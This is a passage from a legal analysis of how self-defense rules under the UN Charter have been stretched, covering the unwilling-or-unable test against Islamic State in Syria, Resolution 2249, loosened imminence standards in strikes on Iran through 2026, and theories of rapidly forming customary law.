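In 2014 Islamic State (ISIL in UN documents) seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. The United States began bombing the group in Iraq on August 8. On September 22 it extended the campaign to Syria, joined by Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with support from Qatar (Security Council Report, 2014). Iraq had asked for help, but Syria had not consented, and Russia was an obstacle to Security Council authorization.

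According to Scharf, the United States tried three other arguments before it settled on self-defense. In August it had justified its first strikes by the need to save some 30,000 Yazidis, members of a Kurdish-speaking religious minority, whom Islamic State had trapped on Mount Sinjar in Iraq. But a rescue in Iraq could not justify a long campaign across the border in Syria. The United States was also wary of a general right of humanitarian intervention. A State Department lawyer later recalled that when NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to protect Kosovo's Albanians, the American government listed its reasons and "mumbled something" about the action being legitimate but not a precedent. At the 2005 World Summit, states endorsed military intervention against atrocities only with the Security Council's authorization.

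American officials also argued that eastern Syria was outside the Syrian government's authority and so "a legal no-man's land". This claim is radical because a state does not lose its rights when it loses control of territory in a civil war. Scharf counts fifteen other countries, including Pakistan, Nigeria and Iraq itself, whose neighbors might have felt free to invade them on the same reasoning.

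John Kerry, the Secretary of State, then suggested to the Senate that the United States might have a right of "hot pursuit", because Islamic State attacked Iraq and retreated into Syria. States have such a right at sea, when a ship flees into international waters, but Scharf finds no authority for it on land. The United States had met with widespread protest when it used the argument to justify chasing the revolutionary Pancho Villa into Mexico in 1916 and bombing Cambodia and Laos in 1969.

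The argument that Washington kept appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (2014), a single page by Samantha Power, the American ambassador. Power wrote that Iraq faced continuing attacks from "safe havens" in Syria and had asked the United States to lead strikes against them. She argued that states "must be able to defend themselves" when the host government "is unwilling or unable to prevent the use of its territory for such attacks", and that Syria had shown that it "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself".

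Defending Iraq was the strongest part of her case. Islamic State was already attacking Iraq on a large scale, so nobody had to predict an attack, and Iraq had asked for help. Her claim about Syria was more doubtful. Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting Islamic State, though much less effectively than Washington wanted. The United States had warned his government that strikes were coming but had not asked its permission. Brunnée and Toope's article also reports critics' objection that losing territory does not prove inability, because Syria could bomb the lost areas just as foreign air forces did. Still, Just Security, an American online forum on national security law, noted at the time that remarks by UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon the same day tended to support the argument that Syria was unable to act.

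Near the end of the letter, Power reported a separate operation against the Khorasan Group, which she described as al-Qaeda elements in Syria. She cited "terrorist threats" to the United States and its allies but did not mention a request from Iraq or any attack. A government could accept her argument about Iraq without accepting this one.

### Resolution 2249

On November 13, 2015, Islamic State gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris. Two weeks earlier, the group had destroyed a Russian airliner over the Sinai. On November 20, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2249, whose full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council ‘Unequivocally’ Condemns ISIL Terrorist Attacks* (2015). In the resolution's fifth paragraph, the Council called on states with the capacity to do so "to take all necessary measures" on territory under Islamic State's control in Syria and Iraq.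 The aims were to prevent and suppress terrorist acts and to "eradicate the safe haven" the group had established.

"All necessary measures" is the Council's usual phrase for military force. The Council also used it in Resolution 1973 on Libya in 2011, and CILJ's *A legal analysis of UN Security Council resolution 2249* discusses this parallel when it warns readers not to treat the new resolution as a "green light for all-out war". In the Libya resolution, the Council acted under Chapter VII and "authorizes" states to take the measures. In 2015 it did not mention Chapter VII and used "calls upon" instead of the usual "authorizes". It also required the measures to comply with international law, "in particular with the United Nations Charter". The 2015 resolution therefore preserved any right a state already had to use force in Syria but did not create a new one.

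The resolution did not settle who had such a right. In September 2001 the Council had recognized self-defense in the preamble to a resolution. In Resolution 2249 it neither mentioned self-defense or Article 51 nor described Syria as unwilling or unable to act. It did note Iraq's letters about a safe haven across the border, and it included Islamic State's "control over significant parts" of Syria and Iraq among its reasons for calling the group an unprecedented threat.

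This wording let governments that disagreed about the law vote for the same text. France had drafted the resolution, and its ambassador, François Delattre, told the Council that collective action could now be based on Article 51. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that France had accepted his country's amendments, including a reference to the Charter as the foundation of anti-terrorism efforts. The American representative repeated that Syria could not and would not suppress the threat. Venezuela's ambassador supported the resolution but complained of military support for terrorist groups and wanted action coordinated with the countries concerned.

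Scharf, who thinks the events of 2015 completed a change in the law, concedes that the Council authorized nothing new and endorsed no particular legal justification. He nevertheless reads the resolution as confirming that force against Islamic State in Syria was permissible. The resolution clearly encouraged the use of force politically, but its text does not confirm that such force was legally permissible.

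The encouragement in Resolution 2249 mattered in Britain, which had bombed Islamic State in Iraq but not in Syria. On December 2, 2015, the House of Commons approved strikes in Syria by 397 votes to 223, and British aircraft began bombing almost immediately. The motion, as recorded in UK Parliament's *MPs approve motion on ISIL in Syria* (2015), welcomed the resolution and quoted its phrase "all necessary measures" but left out the qualification about international law that followed. According to the text printed in The Herald, the motion also noted a "clear legal basis" for defending Britain and its allies under the Charter.

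### What the coalition told the Security Council

The coalition's Article 51 letters to the Security Council show which legal arguments governments were willing to make formally. The table follows Brunnée and Toope's comparison of the letters.

| Government | Date of letter | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2014 | Defense of Iraq; Syria unwilling or unable to act |
| Britain | November 2014 | Defense of Iraq; support for other states' strikes in Syria |
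| Canada | March 2015 | Similar to the American letter |
| Australia | September 2015 | Similar to the American letter |
| France | September 2015 | Article 51 in general terms |
| Britain | December 2015 | Necessary and proportionate measures, citing Resolution 2249 |
| Germany | December 2015 | Self-defense on territory Syria did not control, citing Resolution 2249 |
| Denmark, Netherlands, Norway | 2016 | Article 51, citing Resolution 2249 |
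| Belgium | June 2016 | Similar to the German letter |

Only Canada and Australia followed the American wording. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 8 September 2015 from the Permanent Representative of France* (2015), France's ambassador instead called Islamic State's acts a "direct and extraordinary threat" to French security. Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates took part in operations without making an explicit legal claim.

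Germany's argument was narrower than the American one. Germany wrote that Islamic State had occupied part of Syria over which the government "does not at this time exercise effective control", and that states could therefore defend themselves there without Syria's consent. Neither a terrorist cell hiding in a city under government control nor bin Laden's house in Abbottabad would meet this condition. Brunnée and Toope cite some commentators who call the German position a "lex ISIL", a special law for one unusually powerful group, and others who consider it a barely concealed version of the unwilling-or-unable test, since a government that has lost control of territory is clearly unable to act there.

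The United States came close to the German position. In a legal report of December 2016, the White House suggested that a state's inability might be clearest where it had "lost or abandoned effective control" of the area. Its example of unwillingness was a state that colluded with terrorists or harbored them and refused to address the threat. These examples fit Syria in 2014 and Afghanistan in 2001 fairly well, but Washington did not limit the right it claimed to such cases. The White House also cited a French letter supporting the test, which Brunnée and Toope discovered Canada had sent.

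### Counting the supporters

In October 2016 Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks published *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?*, a survey of governments' positions. According to Brunnée and Toope, they counted ten states as explicitly endorsing the test: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa endorsed it implicitly. Nine states were ambiguous, and Cuba, Ecuador, Syria and Venezuela objected.

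Brunnée and Toope reviewed much of the same evidence and found only five supporters. They considered the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey unequivocal and Britain ambiguous. They removed Germany and Belgium because those states had relied on a rule about territory a government no longer controls, which is not the unwilling-or-unable test. They doubted Russia, which had made the argument about Georgia but called American strikes in Syria illegal, and Canada, where a new government had ended its air strikes. The Czech Republic had said it was unsure whether the test was part of customary law.

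Whether Britain counts as having endorsed the test depends on which documents are used. Prime Minister David Cameron used the language of the test in two public statements in November 2015, and Chachko and Deeks counted this as an endorsement. But the government did not use the phrase in any of its three letters to the Security Council about force in Syria and Iraq. A letter to the Council is better evidence of a claim meant for other states, though a prime minister's account to Parliament of why a war is lawful is surely evidence too.

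Brunnée and Toope contrast these few supporters with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a loose grouping of mostly developing countries. At their summit in September 2016, they declared that Article 51 "is restrictive and should not be re-written or re-interpreted". However, the declaration does not mention the test, and a government that joins a bloc's statement may not hold every view in it.

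Some members of the movement showed as much on February 24, 2021, when Mexico convened an informal meeting of the Security Council on self-defense against non-state actors. States could discuss the law there without having to judge an ally's latest operation. The law professor Adil Haque sorted their statements in Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021). Brazil, China, Mexico and Sri Lanka rejected force without the host state's consent. Austria would allow it where the host's authority had completely collapsed. Nine states asserted a broad right to use force: Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Haque found seven others ambiguous, and the other thirteen participants avoided the question or said nothing from which he could infer a position.

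India, which like Azerbaijan belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, told the meeting that Article 51 is "not confined" to attacks by states. It listed three conditions for using force: repeated attacks, an unwilling host state, and a host that actively supported and sponsored the attack. Haque thinks India probably meant all three to apply together, which would rule out using force in a state that was merely too weak to stop the attacks. Russia accepted that terrorists can commit an armed attack but said that a victim must seek the cooperation and consent of a government that is doing all it can against them. Russia did not say what should happen if that government refused.

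Haque counted governments that accept a broad right of self-defense against armed groups, whereas Brunnée and Toope counted those that accept one particular condition for using it. His nine states therefore do not represent a rise from their five. Israel, Canada and Germany are also not among the speakers he classified, while Azerbaijan and Estonia were not on the earlier lists of supporters. Only the United States, Britain, Australia and Turkey appear as supporters in all three counts.

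Some governments had changed their stated positions in the meantime. Belgium no longer based its position on the host state's loss of territory. In 2019, France had declared that it did not recognize self-defense against groups whose acts were not attributable to a state, but it treated Islamic State as an exceptional "quasi-State". In 2021 it said more generally that some non-state groups could now commit armed attacks. Haque suspects that France did not intend to change its policy, but he sees signs that Belgium, France and Norway may be drifting toward the broad view. He regrets this because he believes the Charter allows self-defense only against an attack by a state.

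The day after the meeting, the United States bombed facilities in Syria that Iraqi militias were using. In its report to the Council, it again described Syria as unwilling or unable. In 2014 Power had written of a host that failed to prevent the use of its territory "for such attacks". Haque noticed that the United States now referred only to the militias' use of Syrian territory, without suggesting that they had launched any attack from there. On that version, a host could lose its protection because a group kept a base on its soil, even if the group fought elsewhere.

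Governments have not agreed on the more basic question of whether states may use force in self-defense against armed groups in other countries, either. Tsagourias (2025) still begins *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* with that question, and discusses the "unable or unwilling" doctrine alongside approaches that require a link to a state.

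## How the requirement of an imminent attack was loosened

The unwilling-or-unable test addresses whom a state may attack and where, but not when the right to use force begins. In most of the cases behind the test, an armed group had already attacked someone, and governments argued about the host state. The timing is harder to justify when a government fears a technology, because it may know exactly which country has the reactor or data center, but no attack has happened yet. The legal case for striking AI facilities abroad would therefore depend heavily on how close an attack must be before a state may use force.

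Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer quoted in Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions on timing. The strictest allows force only once an attack has occurred. A more permissive view also allows anticipatory self-defense against an imminent attack. The widest allows preventive force against a threat that may develop later, and most international lawyers reject it. After 2001 the United States and a few allies broadened what counted as imminent, and seldom defended preventive force under that name.

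### The 2002 strategy and the invasion of Iraq

The White House's *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 acknowledged that lawyers had often allowed a first strike only against an imminent threat, usually "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces preparing to attack". It said that terrorists and "rogue states" with weapons of mass destruction would give no such warning, so it proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies. It also argued that a greater threat strengthens the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack" (quoted in PBS 2002).

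A mobilized army shows that a government means to attack and will probably do so soon. Without that evidence, a threatened state has to infer from its enemy's hostility and weapons that an attack is coming. If the size of the possible harm can make up for uncertainty, a state that fears a sufficiently terrible weapon can justify striking first with very little evidence that anyone is about to use it.

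In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq, which they accused of keeping weapons of mass destruction. Many people remember the war as the first use of the new doctrine. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, writes in *When is it right to fight?* that a claim to self-defense against attacks "neither actual nor imminent" circulated before the invasion and alarmed Kofi Annan.

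The invaders formally relied on a different legal ground. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, points out in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the United States cited Iraq's breach of a Security Council ceasefire resolution. The Council had made the 1991 ceasefire in the Kuwait war conditional on Iraq's disarmament, and in November 2002 it declared Iraq in material breach. The United States argued that the breach revived the authorization of force in Resolution 678. Critics replied that only the Council could revive it.

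On March 7, 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that international law recognized no right of pre-emption beyond a proportionate response to an imminent attack. The Iraq war is weak evidence for a right of preventive self-defense because the governments that fought it relied on a different legal justification.

### From the UN panel to the Bethlehem Principles

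After the invasion, Annan asked a panel of senior former officials, including Evans, how the United Nations should deal with new threats. Their report, *A more secure world* (2004), accepted that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it, and the response is proportionate. The panel refused to extend this to threats that might be real but were not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the capacity to make nuclear weapons.

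The panel wanted governments with good evidence of such a threat to take it to the Security Council. It argued that if the Council declined to authorize force, there would "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. The panel warned that letting one state act alone on such fears would be "to allow all" to do so.

This reasoning assumes that a state can deal with a distant threat later, which is not always true. If a government builds a weapon in secret or buries it too deep for bombs to reach, the last chance to stop it may come long before any attack. The panel also relied on the Security Council, where any of five states can veto action.

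In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, published a set of principles on self-defense against armed groups in the *American Journal of International Law*. He had discussed the subject with officials from several countries, but he did not present the principles as any government's position. Principle 8 lists the circumstances a state should consider in deciding whether an attack is imminent:

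- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- the likelihood of other opportunities to act effectively with less collateral harm

Immediacy is now one factor among several. Bethlehem added that a state need not know where an attack will take place or exactly what form it will take, provided the state has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking the attack is imminent. He did not say how to weigh the factors against each other. A state could therefore call a fairly distant attack imminent if the harm would be enormous and the state might not get another chance to prevent it.

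Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, adopted these factors in an April 2016 speech on the campaign against Islamic State (Lawfare, *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*). The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed them in January 2017, and his Australian counterpart, George Brandis, did so that April. All three were concerned mainly with terrorists. Wright accepted a looser test of imminence, but he denied that Britain claimed a right to use force to stop a threat from materializing in the first place. Goldsmith had rejected such preventive force in 2003.

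### The last window and the accumulation of events

In 2003, Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed a more definite test, which lawyers call the "last window of opportunity." He restates it in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this test, a state may strike before an attack if its adversary is able to attack and has irrevocably committed itself to doing so, and if the state would lose its chance of an effective defense by waiting. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive, and it is unlawful unless the Security Council authorizes it.

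American officials used similar reasoning to defend the killing of suspected terrorists. In 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder said that deciding whether a threat was imminent included considering "the relevant window of opportunity to act", and that the president did not have to wait for "some theoretical end-stage of planning". Suppose American intelligence finds a bomb-maker who has attacked before and is about to disappear into a city. The next attack may be months away, but this may be the last chance to stop him. His earlier attacks are evidence of his capability and commitment. A state that has never attacked provides no such evidence, so its adversary has to predict what it will do.

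Under "accumulation of events" reasoning, a government treats several past attacks as a single armed attack, even if each was too small to count as one. It may also argue that the series makes another attack likely. In December 2019 rockets fired by an Iranian-backed militia killed an American contractor in Iraq, and the militia then organized an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad. In January 2020 the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, an Iranian general, and told the Security Council of "an escalating series of armed attacks" by Iran and militias it supported.

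The idea has some judicial support. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice considered several alleged Iranian attacks on American interests together, although it found that even cumulatively they did not amount to an armed attack. It is hard to decide when a series of attacks has ended. If past attacks count indefinitely, a state that carried them out can never regain the full protection of the ban on force.

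### The bombing of Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed anticipatory self-defense, telling the Security Council that Iraq intended to build atomic bombs. The Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation of the Charter". That November, the General Assembly called it an act of aggression by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions.

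The United States voted for the Council's resolution. In Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), Finucane quotes the American view that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that the "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not by itself a sufficient reason for force. But the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council that she had voted for the resolution for a narrower reason, which was that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her argument implied that a state might be allowed to bomb a reactor once diplomacy had failed.

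Israel bombed another reactor, at Al-Kibar in Syria, in 2007. It did not admit to the raid until 2018, so for a decade other governments had no Israeli legal claim to accept or reject.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. Israel's ambassador, Danon, sent the Security Council a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar explaining the operation (*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 2025). Sa'ar called Iran's nuclear and missile programs an "existential and imminent threat". He wrote that diplomacy had failed and that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons".

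Sa'ar also described Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and its support for Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. But he did not expressly invoke self-defense or mention Article 51, as Adil Haque noted in Just Security. Sa'ar may have left the legal basis vague on purpose, because a general appeal to security and survival is harder to test against the Charter.

The operation did not clearly meet Schmitt's own test. Nobody claimed that Iran already had a nuclear weapon. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had reported her agencies' assessment that Iran was not building one. Iran and the United States were due to hold further talks on June 15. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before the attack, and Iranian leaders had for decades called for Israel's destruction.

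Schmitt suggested relaxing the condition of capability so that it would be enough for Iran to be likely to acquire the capability soon, because nuclear weapons are dangerous and easy to hide underground. He concluded that lawyers could make a "colorable" case either way. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) points out that Schmitt had required actual capability when he applied the test to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The critic asks how near a future capability must be, whether a week, a month or a year, and whether a state with weaker bombs could strike sooner because hardened sites would withstand its weapons earlier. The objection is strong because the relaxed condition no longer separates an adversary that can attack from one that may later be able to.

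Others thought the strikes were clearly lawful. Zipperstein and Tucker argued in the journal *JUSTICE* that a nuclear attack would be catastrophic and that Israel was unlikely to get another chance to prevent it with less collateral damage. They were applying to a state two of the factors that Bethlehem had written for armed groups. An article in Völkerrechtsblog concluded that the strikes were unlawful even if imminence does not depend on how soon an attack would come, because nobody had shown that Iran's leaders had committed themselves to a nuclear attack.

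On June 22, 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the diplomat Dorothy Shea cited Article 51 and claimed collective self-defense of Israel. She wrote that the aim was to stop Iran from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", and that the Council should consider the threat in light of more than four decades of Iranian attacks. She thus justified a preventive aim by pointing to past attacks.

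Governments divided much as they often do over Israel. Twenty-one mostly Muslim states condemned the Israeli strikes, and China and Russia criticized them too. In July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Iran, called the strikes on Iran a violation of international law. Western governments were milder. France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to Cohen and Shany in Just Security. After the American strikes, several close allies called for negotiations while noting the danger of Iran's nuclear program, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations around the world react to U.S. strikes on Iran* (2025). The Security Council did not condemn the strikes as it had condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but by then the United States, which can veto the Council's resolutions, had joined the bombing.

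### The war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They killed its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and struck its armed forces and missile production. This time both governments invoked Article 51 in letters to the Security Council, as Meletis reported in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (2026).

The American ambassador, Michael Waltz, set out his government's case in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He described the war as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict and claimed that the United States was defending both itself and Israel. He wrote that any assessment of imminence had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", and his examples began with the 1979 seizure of the American embassy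 in Tehran. This argument extends accumulation of events over 47 years and includes conduct inside Iran that was not an attack on another state.

On April 21 the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer opinion, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He argued that attacks by Iran and its proxies had started an armed conflict by June 2025 at the latest, and that the ceasefire that month had only paused it. In an ongoing conflict, he wrote, a state need not show that a new attack is imminent, or reapply the tests of necessity and proportionality, before each operation. He stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

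Finucane objects that Rubinstein confused the law on whether a state may use force with the law on how states must fight once an armed conflict exists. On some views, the capture of a single soldier is enough for the law on how states fight to apply. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's invasion in 2022 lawful. Finucane also notes that President Donald Trump had declared an "Official END" to the fighting in June 2025.

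Rubinstein relied on a 2016 speech in which Egan said that a state need not reassess imminence before every action against an armed group in a continuing conflict. Egan was speaking of a group against which the state had already lawfully used force, and he still required necessity and proportionality. Rubinstein extended this rule about Islamic State to a country of about 90 million people, eight months after a ceasefire. This is the most direct example in these documents of an American official applying an argument about terrorists to a state.

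Rubinstein made the last-window argument only as a fallback. He wrote in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to defend civilians against a nuclear attack by Iran or another "rogue regime" would come "before it obtains a nuclear weapon and the ability to attack with it". His version would allow force because the state did not yet have that ability, whereas under Schmitt's original test such a state could not be about to attack.

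Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen collected early reactions in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026). The table groups the governments and the regional body whose positions they describe most clearly.

| Position | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Supported the operation | Albania, Australia, Canada, Ukraine |
| Supported its aims without judging its legality | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand |
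| Rejected or criticized its legality | Belgium, France, Italy, Spain |
| Condemned the operation | China, Russia |
| Condemned both the operation and Iran's response | African Union |

A government could judge the operation unlawful and still consider it justified. Belgium's foreign minister said that it did not comply with international law but called it "justified for global security".

Iran retaliated against neighboring states as well as its attackers. On March 11 the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan in *Resolution 2817 (2026)* (2026). According to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), 136 countries sponsored the resolution. That figure measures opposition to Iran's retaliation, not support for the war that provoked it. The United States could have vetoed any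 similar resolution against itself, but the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect observed that at the Council's emergency meeting on February 28, few members criticized the American and Israeli attack in the way they criticized Iran's response.

### How far tolerance extended to preventive force

Reactions had clearly softened since 1981, when the United States joined in condemning Israel for bombing the Osirak reactor. In 2026 several democracies welcomed a war against a whole state, but supporters seldom endorsed a legal rule that would allow it. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that "categorizing the events under international law will have relatively little effect", and the Belgian defense minister left the legal question to lawyers. Such statements set the law aside, so they are poor evidence of *opinio juris*.

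Shany and Cohen suggest that the mild reactions may point to a revived idea of self-preservation, under which the law cannot stop a state from removing a threat to its existence. They call this prospect "highly problematic" but think the Security Council's failure to deal with Iran helps explain it. Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton reply in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) that neither attacker proposed a rule it would let other states use. They attribute the allies' caution to fear of Trump or hope for a good outcome. This account of the allies' motives is partly guesswork, but Dannenbaum and Hamilton are right that nobody proposed a general rule of self-preservation for states to accept.

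The last-window test also has few declared supporters. The critic in Opinio Juris counts at most four: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers condemned "the doctrine of pre-emptive attack" in 2019. Even if some members do not share every view in that declaration, the imbalance is larger than for the unwilling-or-unable test, which at least Canada and Turkey had also endorsed.

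These arguments were also unusually easy to make against Iran, which had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024 and supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israelis and Americans. Both states that attacked Iran relied on this history. Governments therefore never had to say whether they would tolerate force against a state whose only offense was to develop a dangerous technology. They extended to the attacks on Iran some of the tolerance they had shown for attacks on armed groups, but this was mostly political indulgence, and Iran's record of violence supported it.

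### Whether Washington still gave legal reasons

Davit Khachatryan argues in *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (Center for International Policy, 2026) that the doctrines after September 11 were contested but were at least attempts to work within the law. By 2026 he sees an "explicit abandonment of any pretense of legal compliance". He cites the American raid on Caracas that January, which captured Venezuela's president and which Washington presented as law enforcement. Trump had also said that only his "own morality" constrained him.

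A contrary argument in Just Security is that both Trump administrations regularly used the language of international law, including collective self-defense, necessity and proportionality, to justify force. Waltz's letter and Rubinstein's opinion support this. *Never-ending War* (Opinio Juris, 2026) treats the opinion as part of a much older American habit of finding legal grounds for intervention. Six decades earlier, government lawyers argued in a memorandum on Vietnam that an armed attack was "not as easily fixed by date and hour" as in traditional warfare.

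The US government was still offering legal arguments, so Khachatryan's charge is more plausible as a complaint that those arguments had little influence on decisions. Rubinstein published his opinion almost two months into the war, and according to ThePrint the State Department posted it on its website without sending it to the media. Finucane, who helped draft earlier letters to the Security Council, found the reasoning unpersuasive but welcomed its publication because other lawyers could now answer it in detail.

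## Whether customary law changed, and how fast

A government cannot expand the right of self-defense alone, because other states have to accept its claim. Lawyers traditionally expected that to take decades. According to Scharf, French courts generally required at least forty years of practice before they recognized an international custom, and German doctrine required thirty. But according to some accounts, a new rule formed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. If they are right, an emergency can change the rules on the use of force before most governments understand what they are agreeing to.

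### Instant custom

The theory of instant custom comes from the early years of space flight. In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng asked whether the UN General Assembly's resolutions on outer space were binding. The Assembly can normally only make recommendations, and there was still little state practice in space from which a custom could develop. Cheng argued that custom requires no practice, only *opinio juris*, the belief that a rule is legally binding. In his view, a rule can exist as soon as states generally hold that belief, and a resolution can be evidence of it.

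Cheng nevertheless concluded that the space resolutions were not binding. He thought that the ban on claiming celestial bodies might become custom "in time", if states upheld it. Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later*, argues that the theory's core feature is dropping the requirement of practice, rather than allowing custom to form quickly, and that the evidence does not support the theory. Sir Robert Jennings, who dissented in *Nicaragua*, called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms". Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called “Instant” Customs in International Law*, also considers it contrary to the nature of custom. The critics have the better argument, because a government gives up little by voting for a General Assembly resolution, and its vote does not show whether it will respect the rule when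 doing so requires a serious sacrifice.

Claims of rapid change in customary law returned after the September 11 attacks. Benjamin Langille wrote in 2003 that the Bush doctrine, President George W. Bush's policy of making no distinction between terrorists and the states that harbor them, had become "an instant custom during the days and weeks following the attacks". Other lawyers spoke of a "constitutional moment", a term that the American scholar Bruce Ackerman had used for abrupt changes in American constitutional law such as the New Deal. Ian Johnstone applied the term to the response to the attacks. *The Response to 9/11* (2013), a chapter in a book by Scharf, quotes him as calling it "a fair inference today that self-defense may be invoked against non-state actors". This conclusion is much narrower than Langille's because it concerns who can commit an armed attack, not a right to attack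 governments that harbor terrorists.

### Grotian moments

Unlike Cheng, Scharf still requires state practice, but he thinks less of it is enough when states urgently need a new rule. He uses the term "Grotian moment" for a period of upheaval in which custom forms unusually fast. The name refers to Hugo Grotius, the Dutch scholar who helped found modern international law.

Scharf's model case is the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders after World War II. Four states negotiated the tribunal's charter and nineteen others joined it. In December 1946 the General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles the tribunal had applied, above all that individuals can be guilty of crimes under international law. By his count this took about a year, and later courts treated the principles as established custom.

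Two of his other examples arose from new technology. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the American coast, which oil companies were learning to drill. No state protested, and within five years half of the world's coastal states had made similar claims. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration on outer space. The practice behind it consisted of a few dozen American and Soviet flights, which the countries below had not protested. Scharf regards the declaration as a statement of customary law, although Cheng had denied that it was binding.

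These precedents fit self-defense poorly. Every coastal state gained its own continental shelf from Truman's claim, and satellites took little from the countries they passed over. A wider right of self-defense benefits the state that uses force but directly harms the host state, so host states have good reason to resist it.

A fast change may also be narrower than its supporters think. Prosecutors at the tribunal for Cambodia's Khmer Rouge leaders argued that Nuremberg had immediately created a broad form of group liability, under which a member of a criminal group could be guilty of foreseeable crimes outside the group's plan. The judges accepted the more basic forms of group liability as custom but refused to apply this one, because they doubted that the Nuremberg tribunal had used it. By the same reasoning, the response to September 11 could have changed the law only to allow what states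 accepted in 2001, which was force against a group whose hosts had knowingly sheltered it and refused to hand over its leaders.

### The test in North Sea Continental Shelf

The main judicial authority for the view that custom can form quickly is *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), a dispute over how to divide the seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted their boundaries with West Germany drawn at an equal distance from each country's coast. A 1958 treaty prescribed this method, but West Germany had not ratified it, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued, among other things, that the method had since become custom.

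In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice held that a new custom can sometimes form in a short time. State practice during that time must be "both extensive and virtually uniform", include the states whose interests are specially affected, and show that states generally recognize a legal obligation. The equal-distance method failed this test because too few states had recognized and applied it. Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* gives the vote against Denmark and the Netherlands as eleven to six. The judges did accept that a coastal state's basic right to its shelf had become custom, 24 years after Truman first claimed it.

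The response to September 11 meets only part of this test. Support for the war in Afghanistan was extensive, and several allies formally claimed a legal right. But the practice was a single war, and governments could back it without agreeing on why it was lawful.

It is also unclear which states are "specially affected". Kisla (2021), in the doctoral thesis *Two or more wrongs make a right?*, says scholars widely hold that the customary right of self-defense has not changed since 2001. He argues that giving special weight to the states most affected by the rule can lead to the opposite conclusion. States that suffer terrorist attacks and respond with force clearly belong in that group, but states whose territory is bombed are surely affected at least as much. Syria and Ecuador, which were both bombed, rejected the wider right. If they count as specially affected, it is hard to call state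 practice virtually uniform.

### Fourteen years from claim to rule

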